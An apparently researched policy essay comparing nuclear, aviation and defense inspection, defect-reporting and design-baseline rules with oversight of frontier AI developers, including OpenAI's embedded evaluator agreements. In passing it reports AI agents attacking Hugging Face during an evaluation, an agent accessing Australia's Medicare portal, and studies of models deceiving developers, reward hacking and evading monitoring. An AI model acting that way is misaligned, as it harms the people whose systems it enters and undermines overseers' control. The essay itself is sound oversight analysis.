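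On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on widely differing terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI selects the staff they can talk to |
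| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behavior | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish what it learns |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), then its monitoring system | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access; the second assessment has only preliminary agreement |
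| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) | Six weeks from early December; at least one internal-only model; OpenAI approves the staff |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other nonpublic information. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

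That last restriction matters most for pre-market insight, because the public will get no results from the models it knows least about. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board receives the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to it.

Apollo negotiated different protections. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it might look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. Under a rule quoted in Mowshowitz's AI newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot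 Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the pilot.

An NRC inspector can report a problem without the plant owner's confirmation. If a mechanic mentions a leaking valve, the inspector can go and look at it, and the owner cannot keep the leak out of the report by declining to comment.

### Employee-like access or an overpromise?

Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves many of the assessors and can choose which employees they speak to. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, so it is not a neutral critic, but the article also cites a footnote in which OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed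 in October.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected in an NPR story that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, which may well deter worried employees from making contact.

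Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI had fired him and two other employees who worked on safety.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A spokesperson said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the program, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

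The reply is a fair defense of starting small, since nobody has run a program like this for long, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept the pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to employee-like access, though it expects a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners and the fact that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. He also noticed that OpenAI had linked the agreements to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

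### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. The table compares their recommendations with the NRC inspector's position and OpenAI's first agreements.

| Question | GovAI paper's recommendation | NRC resident inspector | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on those agents, and model alignment (whether models do as intended) | Anything that bears on the safety or security of the plant | Agreed models, training runs and tests |
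| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents, with the same access as the company's own risk staff | The same access as a plant employee | Selected material; approved staff only, for Apollo |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | As long as the plant operates | Six weeks for Transluce; four months for Apollo |
| When do they look? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | At any hour, without warning | During the agreed period |
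| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed beforehand | Federal rules, the same for every plant | A separate agreement with each assessor |
| What does the public learn? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | A report normally every quarter, with graded findings | Reports with redactions |
| Who hears serious concerns? | A named safety executive, then the board; a government body later | NRC managers, who can order a shutdown | For Transluce, executives and the board's safety committee |

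The GovAI paper comes closest to the NRC on access and duration. It recommends that a developer grant any request for relevant information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should give to the evaluator. But without a law, an evaluator can do little about a bad reason except complain to the board or publish the refusal.

Payment arrangements also leave evaluators more exposed to company pressure than inspectors are. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR does not take payment from AI companies either, but it has acknowledged that free computing and access to nonpublic models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator who annoys a company may not be invited back, whereas an NRC inspector who annoys a plant's owner keeps the job and the access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told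 NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, got four days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra instead of the agreed five, although the standard it follows says evaluators often need at least 20.

The resident inspector reports first to the government. Charnock and colleagues consider sending serious findings to a government body, but they expect that to be difficult while assessments remain voluntary, so they initially recommend reporting only as far as the company's board. Transluce's published terms name no government recipient. For now, these evaluators could tell the board and the public more about OpenAI without giving CAISI anything beyond what anyone can read online.

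Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) addresses a different weakness, warning that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in development decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo follows this design and covers four claims, one of which is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

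A specific claim gives evaluators something they can disprove, and it stops a developer from passing an assessment on vague assurances. But it also steers evaluators toward subjects the developer has thought about. Davis-Besse's owner made false claims about its reactor lid, and to discover this, inspectors would have needed to follow up on the clogged filters, which no claim covered. Embedded evaluators should therefore have some time and access left over for whatever looks odd.

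### Guarding against capture

An inspector who sees the same managers every day for years may start to share their view of what counts as a problem. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of the company it oversees. The NRC limits resident inspectors to seven years at one site and bars its staff from owning shares in many nuclear companies. The plant agency's military commanders typically move on after two or three years, but its civilian specialists can stay much longer.

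Examiners may also go easy on a company they hope to join. Federal law bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave their agency, from taking paid work from a bank they examined. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators, covering both the developer they assessed and its competitors.

The AI field would struggle to find enough people to staff teams under such rules. The NRC needs roughly 15 new inspectors a year to fill about 100 posts on seven-year tours, and it can train them from a staff of thousands. If the five developers with CAISI agreements each hosted a team the size of Apollo's, and evaluators spent one year inside and the next away, the field would need 60 qualified people. METR and Redwood, two of the most experienced groups, sent one researcher each to the OpenAI monitoring pilot. Many people qualified for the work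 have worked at one of these companies or have friends there, and Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everyone with such connections would be impractical.

Rotation also puts trade secrets at greater risk at AI companies than at nuclear plants. An inspector who moves from a plant in Ohio to one in Georgia carries little that the first owner wants to hide from the second, and reactor operators share safety lessons through an industry body. An evaluator who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would know how a direct competitor trains its models. According to CNA, AI companies already worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals.

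Very short tours would weaken the evaluators too, since METR found the flaw at Anthropic only because it understood the company's systems. A workable rule might be that evaluators spend one or two years with a single developer, then return to their own organization, with a paid year before they join any AI company. During the tour, colleagues who have never worked inside the developer could review each report, as Charnock and colleagues recommend where there are too few people to rotate.

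Congress could also put one or two CAISI employees in each team and give them access on the same terms as an NRC resident inspector. The developer could not veto these employees, their careers would not depend on its goodwill, and the government would get the unredacted findings. They would need to work alongside specialists from groups such as METR and Apollo, because CAISI is small and cannot match the salaries AI companies pay.

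## Requiring reports of defects

Inspectors in a nuclear plant, or evaluators inside an AI company, see only a small part of what goes on there. Nuclear, aviation and defense rules therefore also require companies to report serious faults themselves, including some that have not yet hurt anyone.

### Four duties to report

Two of the rules cover the nuclear industry. Part 21 of the NRC's regulations applies mainly to suppliers and designers, and section 50.55(e) applies to companies building a plant. Section 21.3 of the aviation rules covers aircraft makers, and a standard contract clause covers defense contractors.

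| Rule | Who must report | When the clock starts | Deadlines | Does it cover products not yet in service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 21 | Suppliers of safety parts, license holders, and applicants for design certification, along with their directors and senior officers | When the company completes the document that first identifies the fault | 60 days to evaluate it; 5 working days to tell a director or senior officer; then 2 days for a first notice to the NRC and 30 for a written report | Yes, once a buyer has the part or the fault is in a certified design |
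| Section 50.55(e) | Holders of permits and licenses to build or manufacture reactors | The same | The same | Yes, during construction |
| Section 21.3 | Holders of type certificates and of approvals to make parts | When the company determines that a reportable fault exists | 24 hours, or the next working day after a weekend or holiday | Only after the FAA has approved the design |
| Defense clause | Contractors and their subcontractors | When the company has credible information about the fault | 72 hours for a first notice; 5 working days for a written one | Yes, if the government is acquiring the item under the contract |

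Part 21, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a defect as a deviation that could create a substantial safety hazard. A deviation is a departure from the technical requirements in a purchase contract or an approved design, and a substantial safety hazard is a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the public's protection. The buyer must normally have received the part or been offered it for acceptance, so a pump that the factory's own inspectors reject does not count. An error in a certified design can count even if nobody has built a plant to it, as with NuScale's first reactor.

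A supplier may not know how a buyer uses its part. If it cannot judge the hazard a defect poses, it must tell its buyers within five working days so that they can judge it themselves. Companies that sell ordinary commercial parts, such as standard bolts, are exempt. Whoever tests such a part and accepts it for safety use has the duty to report instead.

The time limit starts with a completed document, so a supplier that is slow to write up a fault gains time. A supplier that used every day allowed could take more than two months to telephone the NRC. The rule limits the delay by requiring an interim report if the evaluation is unfinished after 60 days.

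The duty falls on directors and senior officers personally. A director or officer who knowingly and consciously fails to give notice faces a civil penalty, and a willful violation can be a crime. The NRC (2026) kept its maximum penalty at $372,240 per violation per day, so a company that hid a defect for 30 days could in theory owe more than $11 million.

Section 50.55(e) goes further than Part 21 in one respect. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of construction permits, early site permits, combined licenses, and manufacturing licenses* also requires a builder to report a significant breakdown in its quality assurance program that could have produced a defect, whether or not it did. For example, if inspectors had signed off welds without looking at them, the builder would have to tell the NRC even if every weld was sound.

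The aviation duty covers 13 events listed in section 21.3, which appears with *Applicability and definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations. They include engine failures, fires caused by a faulty system, and flight control faults that interfere with normal control. A manufacturer must report a fault that has caused one of these events. It must also report a defect that could cause one, if the product has already left the manufacturer's quality system. The U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* sets a maximum of $75,000 per violation for a large company. Section 21.3 doesn't cover prototypes because nobody holds a certificate for them yet, although the 2020 reform requires some disclosure during certification.

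The weak point is that the manufacturer decides whether a fault must be reported. In 2017 Boeing engineers found that an alert on the 737 MAX, meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, did not work on most of the planes. Boeing judged that the fault did not affect safety and told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash, more than a year later.

The defense clause leaves less room for that kind of delay. *Notification of Potential Safety Issues* (2023), part of the Defense Department's procurement rules (DFARS), defines information as credible if it supports a reasonable belief that an event has occurred or will occur. The contractor must report any fault in a part listed as critical to safety. For other parts of a system, it must report faults that may cause death, permanent disability, hospitalization, the loss of a weapon system or more than $1 million in property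 damage. Reporting is not an admission of responsibility. The clause sets no penalty, so the government must rely on its other rights under the contract.

The department also puts the clause into DFARS contracts for commercial products that are part of a larger system. A developer whose model became part of a weapon might therefore already have to notify the Pentagon within 72 hours.

### A valve notice and the plants it reached

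In some Anchor/Darling valves, a motor turns a stem that raises and lowers a pair of discs inside a pipe. If the pin securing the stem to the discs breaks, the stem can come loose and may then move without moving the discs. These valves are part of emergency cooling systems, so a valve that fails to open could keep water from the reactor.

NRC's *Event Reports For 07/11/2017* (2017) gives December 29, 2012 as the event date for a fault of this kind. Flowserve, the company responsible for the valves, dated its Part 21 letter February 25, 2013. The NRC logged the notice on March 1, 62 days after the event date, which is roughly the time the rule allows.

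Plant owners took much longer to act on the notice. An association of boiling water reactor owners wrote recommendations for responding to it, and revised them in April 2016 after one owner took apart 26 suspect valves and found problems in 24, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Broken Valve in Emergency System at LaSalle Nuclear Plant*. In February 2017, a valve in an emergency cooling system at the LaSalle plant in Illinois failed when its stem separated from its discs. The plant's owner, Exelon, notified the NRC in April, and a special inspection team arrived within two weeks.

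The response then sped up. On June 15 the NRC sent plants an information notice, *AnchorDarling double disc gate valve check pin and stem-disc separation failures* (2017), which covered the LaSalle event and six others with the same cause. On July 11 Flowserve updated its original report in *Stem-Wedge Separation of an Anchor/Darling Double Disc Gate Valve* (2017) and attached a list of affected customers and plants. NRC inspectors visited its factory six days later to check its compliance with Part 21, and in August they issued a notice of nonconformance.

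By then the owners were on the fourth revision of their advice, *Recommendations to Resolve Flowserve 10CFR Part 21 Notification* (Neckowicz, Trappett and Smith, 2017). The industry agreed to give the NRC information on its valves by the end of the year. NRC staff and the Nuclear Energy Institute were still meeting about the response in February 2018, five years after the first notice.

The NRC's summary of a 2017 meeting suggests one reason. The 2013 notices had focused on how tightly workers screwed the stem into the discs, but later failures pointed to the design of a collar on the stem. Flowserve had met the deadline with an incomplete explanation, and an owner who checked only the tightness could have missed the problem. Early notice is still better than late notice, but somebody has to keep testing the first explanation against new failures.

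The case also shows why sales records are useful. Suppliers must keep a list of buyers for 10 years after delivering a safety part, and for 15 years if they supplied a certified design. Flowserve could therefore name the plants where another valve might fail.

### What AI developers must report

California's SB 53 was the first US law to require frontier developers to report safety incidents. It has four triggers. Three of them require harm:

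- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about, which the California Assembly described as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.

The fourth does not. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

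A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to Mayer Brown (2025). If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use, so the law can cover unreleased models. Large developers that fail to report face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state may share reports with the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), but the public will see only an annual summary without names.

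New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's definitions but shortens the main deadline to 72 hours. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's office, that period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets specific deadlines. The time allowed for the first report depends on the harm and is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

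| Rule | What triggers a report | Time for the first report | Is an unreleased model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | Death, injury or catastrophe; or deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
| New York, from January 2027 | Largely the same | 72 hours; 24 hours in an emergency | Probably, under the same definitions |
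| EU code of practice | Serious harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Doubtful if the model has never been on the EU market |

None of these rules contains a general duty to report a dangerous flaw that a developer finds in testing. If thieves copied a model's weights, the EU code would give the developer five days to report it, while California would not require a report until someone was hurt. An aircraft maker must report a defect in a delivered aircraft that could cause a crash, even if none has crashed.

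### The clocks on two incidents from 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. If each rule had applied, and its clock had started that day, the first notice would have been due on these dates:

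| Rule | Latest date for the first notice |
|---|---|
| Aviation, section 21.3 | July 21 |
| Defense clause | July 23 |
| New York's RAISE Act | July 23 |
| EU code, for a cybersecurity breach | July 25 |
| California's SB 53 | August 4 |
| Nuclear, Part 21 | September 27, with an interim report due by September 18 if the evaluation was unfinished |

Only the California law and the EU code could have applied in July, and it is unclear whether either did. There were no reports of deaths or injuries, so California's reporting duty would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the sense of the fourth trigger. Lawyers could also argue over whether the evaluation was designed to provoke that behavior. The EU code would apply only if it covered the model involved. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that state law exempts incident reports from public-records requests,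 so outsiders cannot easily check whether a developer filed one.

When the reporting clock starts matters as much as how long it runs. Hugging Face knew of the attack at least four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause, and a clock that starts with the developer's discovery would not have run during those days. A better rule would start the clock when the developer receives a credible complaint from a victim, as the wording of the defense clause would.

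In the second incident, an AI agent gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this in September, at least two months later. If the developer noticed the access when it happened, the delay was longer than any of the AI deadlines allow. If it noticed only in September, it might have met all of them, and the fault would be in its monitoring. A reporting law should require the developer to state when the event happened, when anyone first noticed signs of it, and when the company concluded that its model was responsible. Part 21 requires only one of these dates, the day the company obtained the information.

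Even a prompt report to California would not have informed Australia, because the state law does not require notice to the victim. The nuclear and defense rules handle this better, because the notice must either go to the buyer or describe the advice that buyers will receive.

### Why the word "defect" fits models badly

The first difficulty is that a model has no specification to deviate from. A valve maker can compare a pin with a drawing, and any difference that violates the contract is a deviation. An AI developer trains a model toward general aims, such as being helpful and refusing dangerous requests, and expects it to fail some of the time. If every wrong answer counted as a deviation, a popular chatbot would produce huge numbers of them a day, but if none did, there would be nothing to report.

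The exemption for commercial parts could shift some of the duty to report defects from developers to their customers. A model could count as a general-purpose component, like a standard bolt, and a hospital or utility that built it into a critical system would have to check it and report faults. That would suit some uses, but under Part 21 a part does not qualify as commercial if the buyer cannot verify the characteristics that matter. Few hospitals could tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, so the developer would have to keep most of the duty.

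Unlike valve faults, flaws in AI also spread across models. One developer may build several products from the same pre-trained model, and a prompt that gets past one company's safeguards often works on a rival's. Part 21 lets a company skip its report if it knows the NRC already has written notice of the defect. That makes sense for valves, because the maker's notice can cover every plant that bought one. But each AI developer would need to test its own models, because the same prompt might do little harm on one and a great deal on another.

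A developer that sells access through its own service knows its customers and, unlike Flowserve, can change the model for all of them at once. Once a company publishes a model's weights, however, people can copy them without leaving a record, so the company has no list of users to notify. A public warning may be the only possible notice, and it would also tell attackers about the flaw.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that fuller safety documentation would help on the first point, because courts and regulators could hold a developer to it. The paper also cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. If a reporting deadline runs from the date a document is finished, developers have an incentive to overlook problems in the same way.

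### A working definition

A developer's own statements to the government can take the place of a specification. Combining that idea with the older rules gives this first draft:

> A reportable defect is a flaw in an identified version of a model, or in the safeguards, tools or monitoring around it. The flaw must be present in a version in use outside the team testing it, and it must meet at least one of these conditions: (1) it makes a material statement to the government about the model untrue; (2) it has caused, or could cause, an event on a published list; or (3) it shows that a test or monitoring system has broken down in a way that could hide a flaw of either of the first two kinds.

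The list would be short, like the FAA's. It could include death or serious injury, unauthorized entry into someone else's computers, loss of control over model weights, a model evading its developer's monitoring, and substantial help toward a weapon capable of mass casualties. The third part follows section 50.55(e). Limiting the requirement to versions in use beyond the testing team follows the rule that a part rejected in the factory is not a defect, and lets developers look for problems without reporting every failed test to the government.

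That limit would have excluded the year's best-known AI incident, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face. The limit should exclude only flaws whose effects stayed within the test and that the developer fixed before anyone else used the version. The definition would then cover both the attack and the Medicare access.

The definition also covers some cases in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Under the third part, Anthropic would have had to report the monitoring flaw that METR found, even if no agent had ever exploited it. Under the first part, a developer would have to report a model that was much better at hacking than it had forecast, although its engineers might consider that a success. Boeing's extension of MCAS to low speeds was a change of this kind, because the software worked as intended but the FAA's description of it was out of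 date.

A prompt that reliably gets a chatbot to give detailed help with a dangerous pathogen would be reportable, but bad tax advice or a prompt that makes the chatbot swear would not. The definition leaves out common harms such as discrimination and fraud because other agencies already handle many of them, and including them would bury the rare reports that need an answer the same day.

The first part rewards vagueness, because a developer that promises nothing has no statements that can turn out to be untrue. The agency would therefore have to prescribe what goes into the pre-training file, and the list of events would apply whatever developers had stated. Companies and officials would also argue constantly over the word "could". Part 21 has the same problem and addresses it with a formal evaluation, but the 60 days it allows is too long for a frontier model.

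The defense clause's timing would suit models better. A developer would give first notice within 72 hours of receiving credible information about a defect, followed by a written report within five working days. It would then send updates until it had found the cause and told other affected parties, because a first explanation can mislead, as in the valve case. Reporting would not count as an admission of fault. Hiding a defect would bring daily penalties and personal liability for senior officers, as it does in the nuclear industry.

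The NRC publishes Part 21 notices, but a notice describing how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. The AI agency could warn other developers privately, give them time to test and fix their models, and then publish, as software companies often do with security holes. Waiting would help less for a model with public weights, because nobody could make every user install the fix. The agency would have to decide case by case when to publish, and it would sometimes do so too early or too late.

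## Fixing what the design is when the product is a frontier model

A company can report a flaw in a specific version of a model only if the company and the government agree on what counts as a version. Officials who oversee reactors, aircraft and weapons settle that question in writing. They record the design, then use fixed criteria to decide which changes they must see before the company makes them.

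### The tiers of a certified reactor

The NRC based its certification of the AP1000, the Westinghouse reactor at the Vogtle plant, on one long design document. The rule, as published on the legal website FindLaw, divides the document's contents into groups with different levels of protection.

| Group | What it contains | How a plant's owner can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The main design descriptions, the inspections and tests the finished plant must pass, and the conditions its site must meet | Ask the NRC for an exemption, which it will refuse if safety would fall significantly |
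| Tier 2* | Specially marked details, such as fire areas and the type of coolant pump | Get NRC approval first; some items, such as details of the steel and concrete wall modules, lose this protection once the plant reaches full power |
| Tier 2 | The rest of the detailed design and the analysis behind it | Make the change without asking, unless it fails one of the tests below |

An owner can't use the freedom of Tier 2 to make a change that also affects Tier 1, Tier 2* or the plant's operating limits. It must also apply for a license amendment if a Tier 2 change would do any of these things:

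1. make an accident already covered in the design document more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new kind of result;
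7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
8. depart from a method of evaluation used in the safety analysis.

The eighth test covers the calculations rather than the plant. An owner can alter a method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and can switch to another only if the NRC has approved it for that purpose. Without this test, an owner could make a weaker design look acceptable by changing the analysis.

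Owners apply these tests themselves. They must keep a written evaluation of each change for as long as the license lasts, and during construction they send the NRC a summary every six months. The process also binds the NRC, which cannot require a different pump just because a new reviewer would prefer one.

Vogtle's protected groups contained too much. The plant's owner needed nearly 200 license amendments during construction, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the agency proposed in July 2026. One entire document had Tier 2* status, so even editing its bibliography required an amendment. The NRC now wants to let owners change Tier 1 design descriptions without approval if the change passes much the same tests as a Tier 2 change. Its chairman expected the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early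 in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

NRC staff warned in 2012 that the tests also did not properly cover some of the features that prevent or limit severe accidents. In the worst case, an owner could have permanently taken such a feature out of service without asking the NRC. The 2026 proposal would close this gap.

### Aircraft types and weapon baselines

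The FAA starts with a much shorter test. Under eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. Using a method the FAA accepts, a manufacturer can approve a minor change before sending the agency any data. For a major change, it must submit the data and show that the changed parts and the areas they affect comply with the rules. The FAA lets the manufacturer decide whether a change is minor or major.

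Another test determines which edition of the rules applies. A changed aircraft must normally meet the rules in force when the company applies for the change, but it can often meet older ones if the FAA finds the change is not significant. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction are not retained, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must consider each change together with all relevant earlier ones, so a manufacturer gains little by dividing a large change into small steps.

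Under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a company must apply for a new type certificate if a change to an aircraft is so extensive that the FAA would need to repeat nearly the whole investigation. Few changes go that far. Boeing, for example, certified the 737 MAX as a change to the original 737 type.

Aircraft rules have a separate test for noise. With a few exceptions, any voluntary change that may make a jet louder counts as an "acoustical change", even if it is otherwise minor. An AI agency could treat particular dangers the same way, so that even a small update would get attention if it might improve a model's help with pathogens.

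The Pentagon tracks a weapon through configuration baselines. These are agreed, recorded descriptions of the product from which officials follow every later change:

- The **functional baseline** describes what the whole system must do and how testers will check it.
- The **allocated baseline** divides those requirements among the parts.
- The **product baseline** describes the parts in enough detail to build them.

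The program office normally controls the functional baseline, according to *Systems Engineering Fundamentals*, a Defense Acquisition University textbook. If the government takes control of the two lower baselines, it generally does so late in development, after the design has stabilized. The contractor can therefore keep changing a circuit board as long as the radar still has the required range.

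Once a baseline is in force, it takes little for a change to count as major. The Department of Defense's *Instructions for Preparation of Engineering Change Proposals Utilizing DD Form 1692* (2018) classify a change as major if it affects any approved baseline, takes the product outside its specified limits, or has one of 21 listed effects. The list includes effects on performance, weight, operator training, the skills users need and the cost of ownership. A change that affects only the price or delivery date is also major. The instructions allow faster handling through an emergency category for changes that cannot wait, say, 24 hours, and an urgent category for changes that cannot wait about 30 days.

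### Six candidates for the design of a model

In all three fields, the record describes a physical product that a factory or construction crew will build. A frontier developer has no single equivalent. At least six things could go into the record, including the system prompt, the standing instructions the developer places before every conversation.

| Candidate | What a reviewer could learn | What would escape | When it stops changing |
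|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and plan | What the developer intends, how much computing it will use and which dangerous material it will leave out | What the model can actually do | Mostly when the run starts, though engineers add data in post-training |
| One checkpoint | The model's abilities at that moment | Anything the developer trains into it later | As soon as engineers save it, but a newer one may replace it within days |
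| Released weights | The abilities of the model behind the product, including what a thief could do with it | Safeguards, tools and models that never go on sale | At release, until the next upgrade |
| Weights with system prompt and safeguards | How the product responds to ordinary and hostile users | What the same weights do under other safeguards, or for the developer's own staff | Never for long, because the developer can edit the prompt and safeguards at any time |
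| Agent with its tools and permissions | What the product can do to other people's computers, money and data | Arrangements that customers build for themselves | Never, and it differs between customers |
| Developer's safety process | How the company tests, protects and approves all its models, including unreleased ones | Whether a particular model is dangerous | It changes over months or years |

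Weights are the easiest to identify. A standard formula can turn a file of weights into a short code, called a cryptographic hash, and changing even one weight will almost certainly produce a different code. A tester who records the hash can later check whether the company released the same file, without keeping a copy.

But the same weights can perform very differently depending on how they are run. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, pointed out that reasoning models do better on many tasks when they have more computing time per question. A developer could raise the limit on that time tenfold, or run hundreds of copies of a small model together on a task that one copy could not finish. A record of the weights alone, such as a hash, would not show either change.

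The training plan has the opposite weakness. Officials can read it before the developer has spent much money, but they learn only what the developer expects. The agent with its tools is closest to what might do harm, but a company that sells access to a model may have thousands of customers, each connecting it to different software. Reviewers could examine the developer's own agent and a few common setups, but not every customer's.

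The weapon baselines avoid the choice because officials control the requirements first and the details later. For a frontier model, the functional baseline might set limits such as how much help the model may give with a dangerous pathogen and which systems it may never access. Officials could fix these limits before training. The weights, prompts and tools would enter the record as the developer settled them.

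### How current rules define a model

Most frontier AI laws begin with a threshold of training compute, which is 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California and the FRONTIER Act. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered this a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, improved through post-training and thinking time. Its much smaller relative o1-mini, which almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

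They also found the operations hard to count:

- Does the computing that produced artificial training data count?
- If a run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier checkpoint, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a model keeps learning after release, is all its use a form of training?
- If a covered model helps design a more efficient successor, does the law cover the successor even when its own training falls below the threshold?

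Lawmakers have answered some of these questions. The EU counts the computing power used to generate synthetic data toward its threshold, and California adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training total. But a threshold only determines whether the law covers a model, not which version officials should examine or when an updated model has become a new one.

The EU defines most clearly what counts as a single model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the same provider later develops from that run is part of the same model, whether before or after it goes on sale. As a rule of thumb, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original.

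This gives the developer one set of duties that lasts for the model's life, so it can't avoid them by renaming an upgrade. The one-third test is less convincing, because a company could create a far more dangerous product with a tiny fraction of that computing by fine-tuning published weights to remove the model's refusals.

**California** requires a public report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a report. As in aviation, the company classifies its own changes, but California has no counterpart to the FAA's list of characteristics. Each developer can write its own test, so two developers may treat the same kind of upgrade differently.

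The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409 allows developers to ask whether "model(s) under development" cross the classified cyber threshold. The order does not define when development starts or ends. A developer could submit an early checkpoint, learn that it falls below the threshold, and then improve its hacking ability in post-training. The order does not require a second determination, though the framework that officials wrote under it may cover this case.

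### One base model, four versions

Suppose a developer completes one large pre-training run in the spring and makes four versions from it:

- In April, several hundred of its engineers start using a research checkpoint to write code.
- In June, it releases a version to the public with further training and full safeguards.
- Also in June, it gives vetted security companies the same weights with fewer safeguards against hacking requests.
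- In September, it trains the June weights further and releases an upgrade that can work unsupervised for longer.

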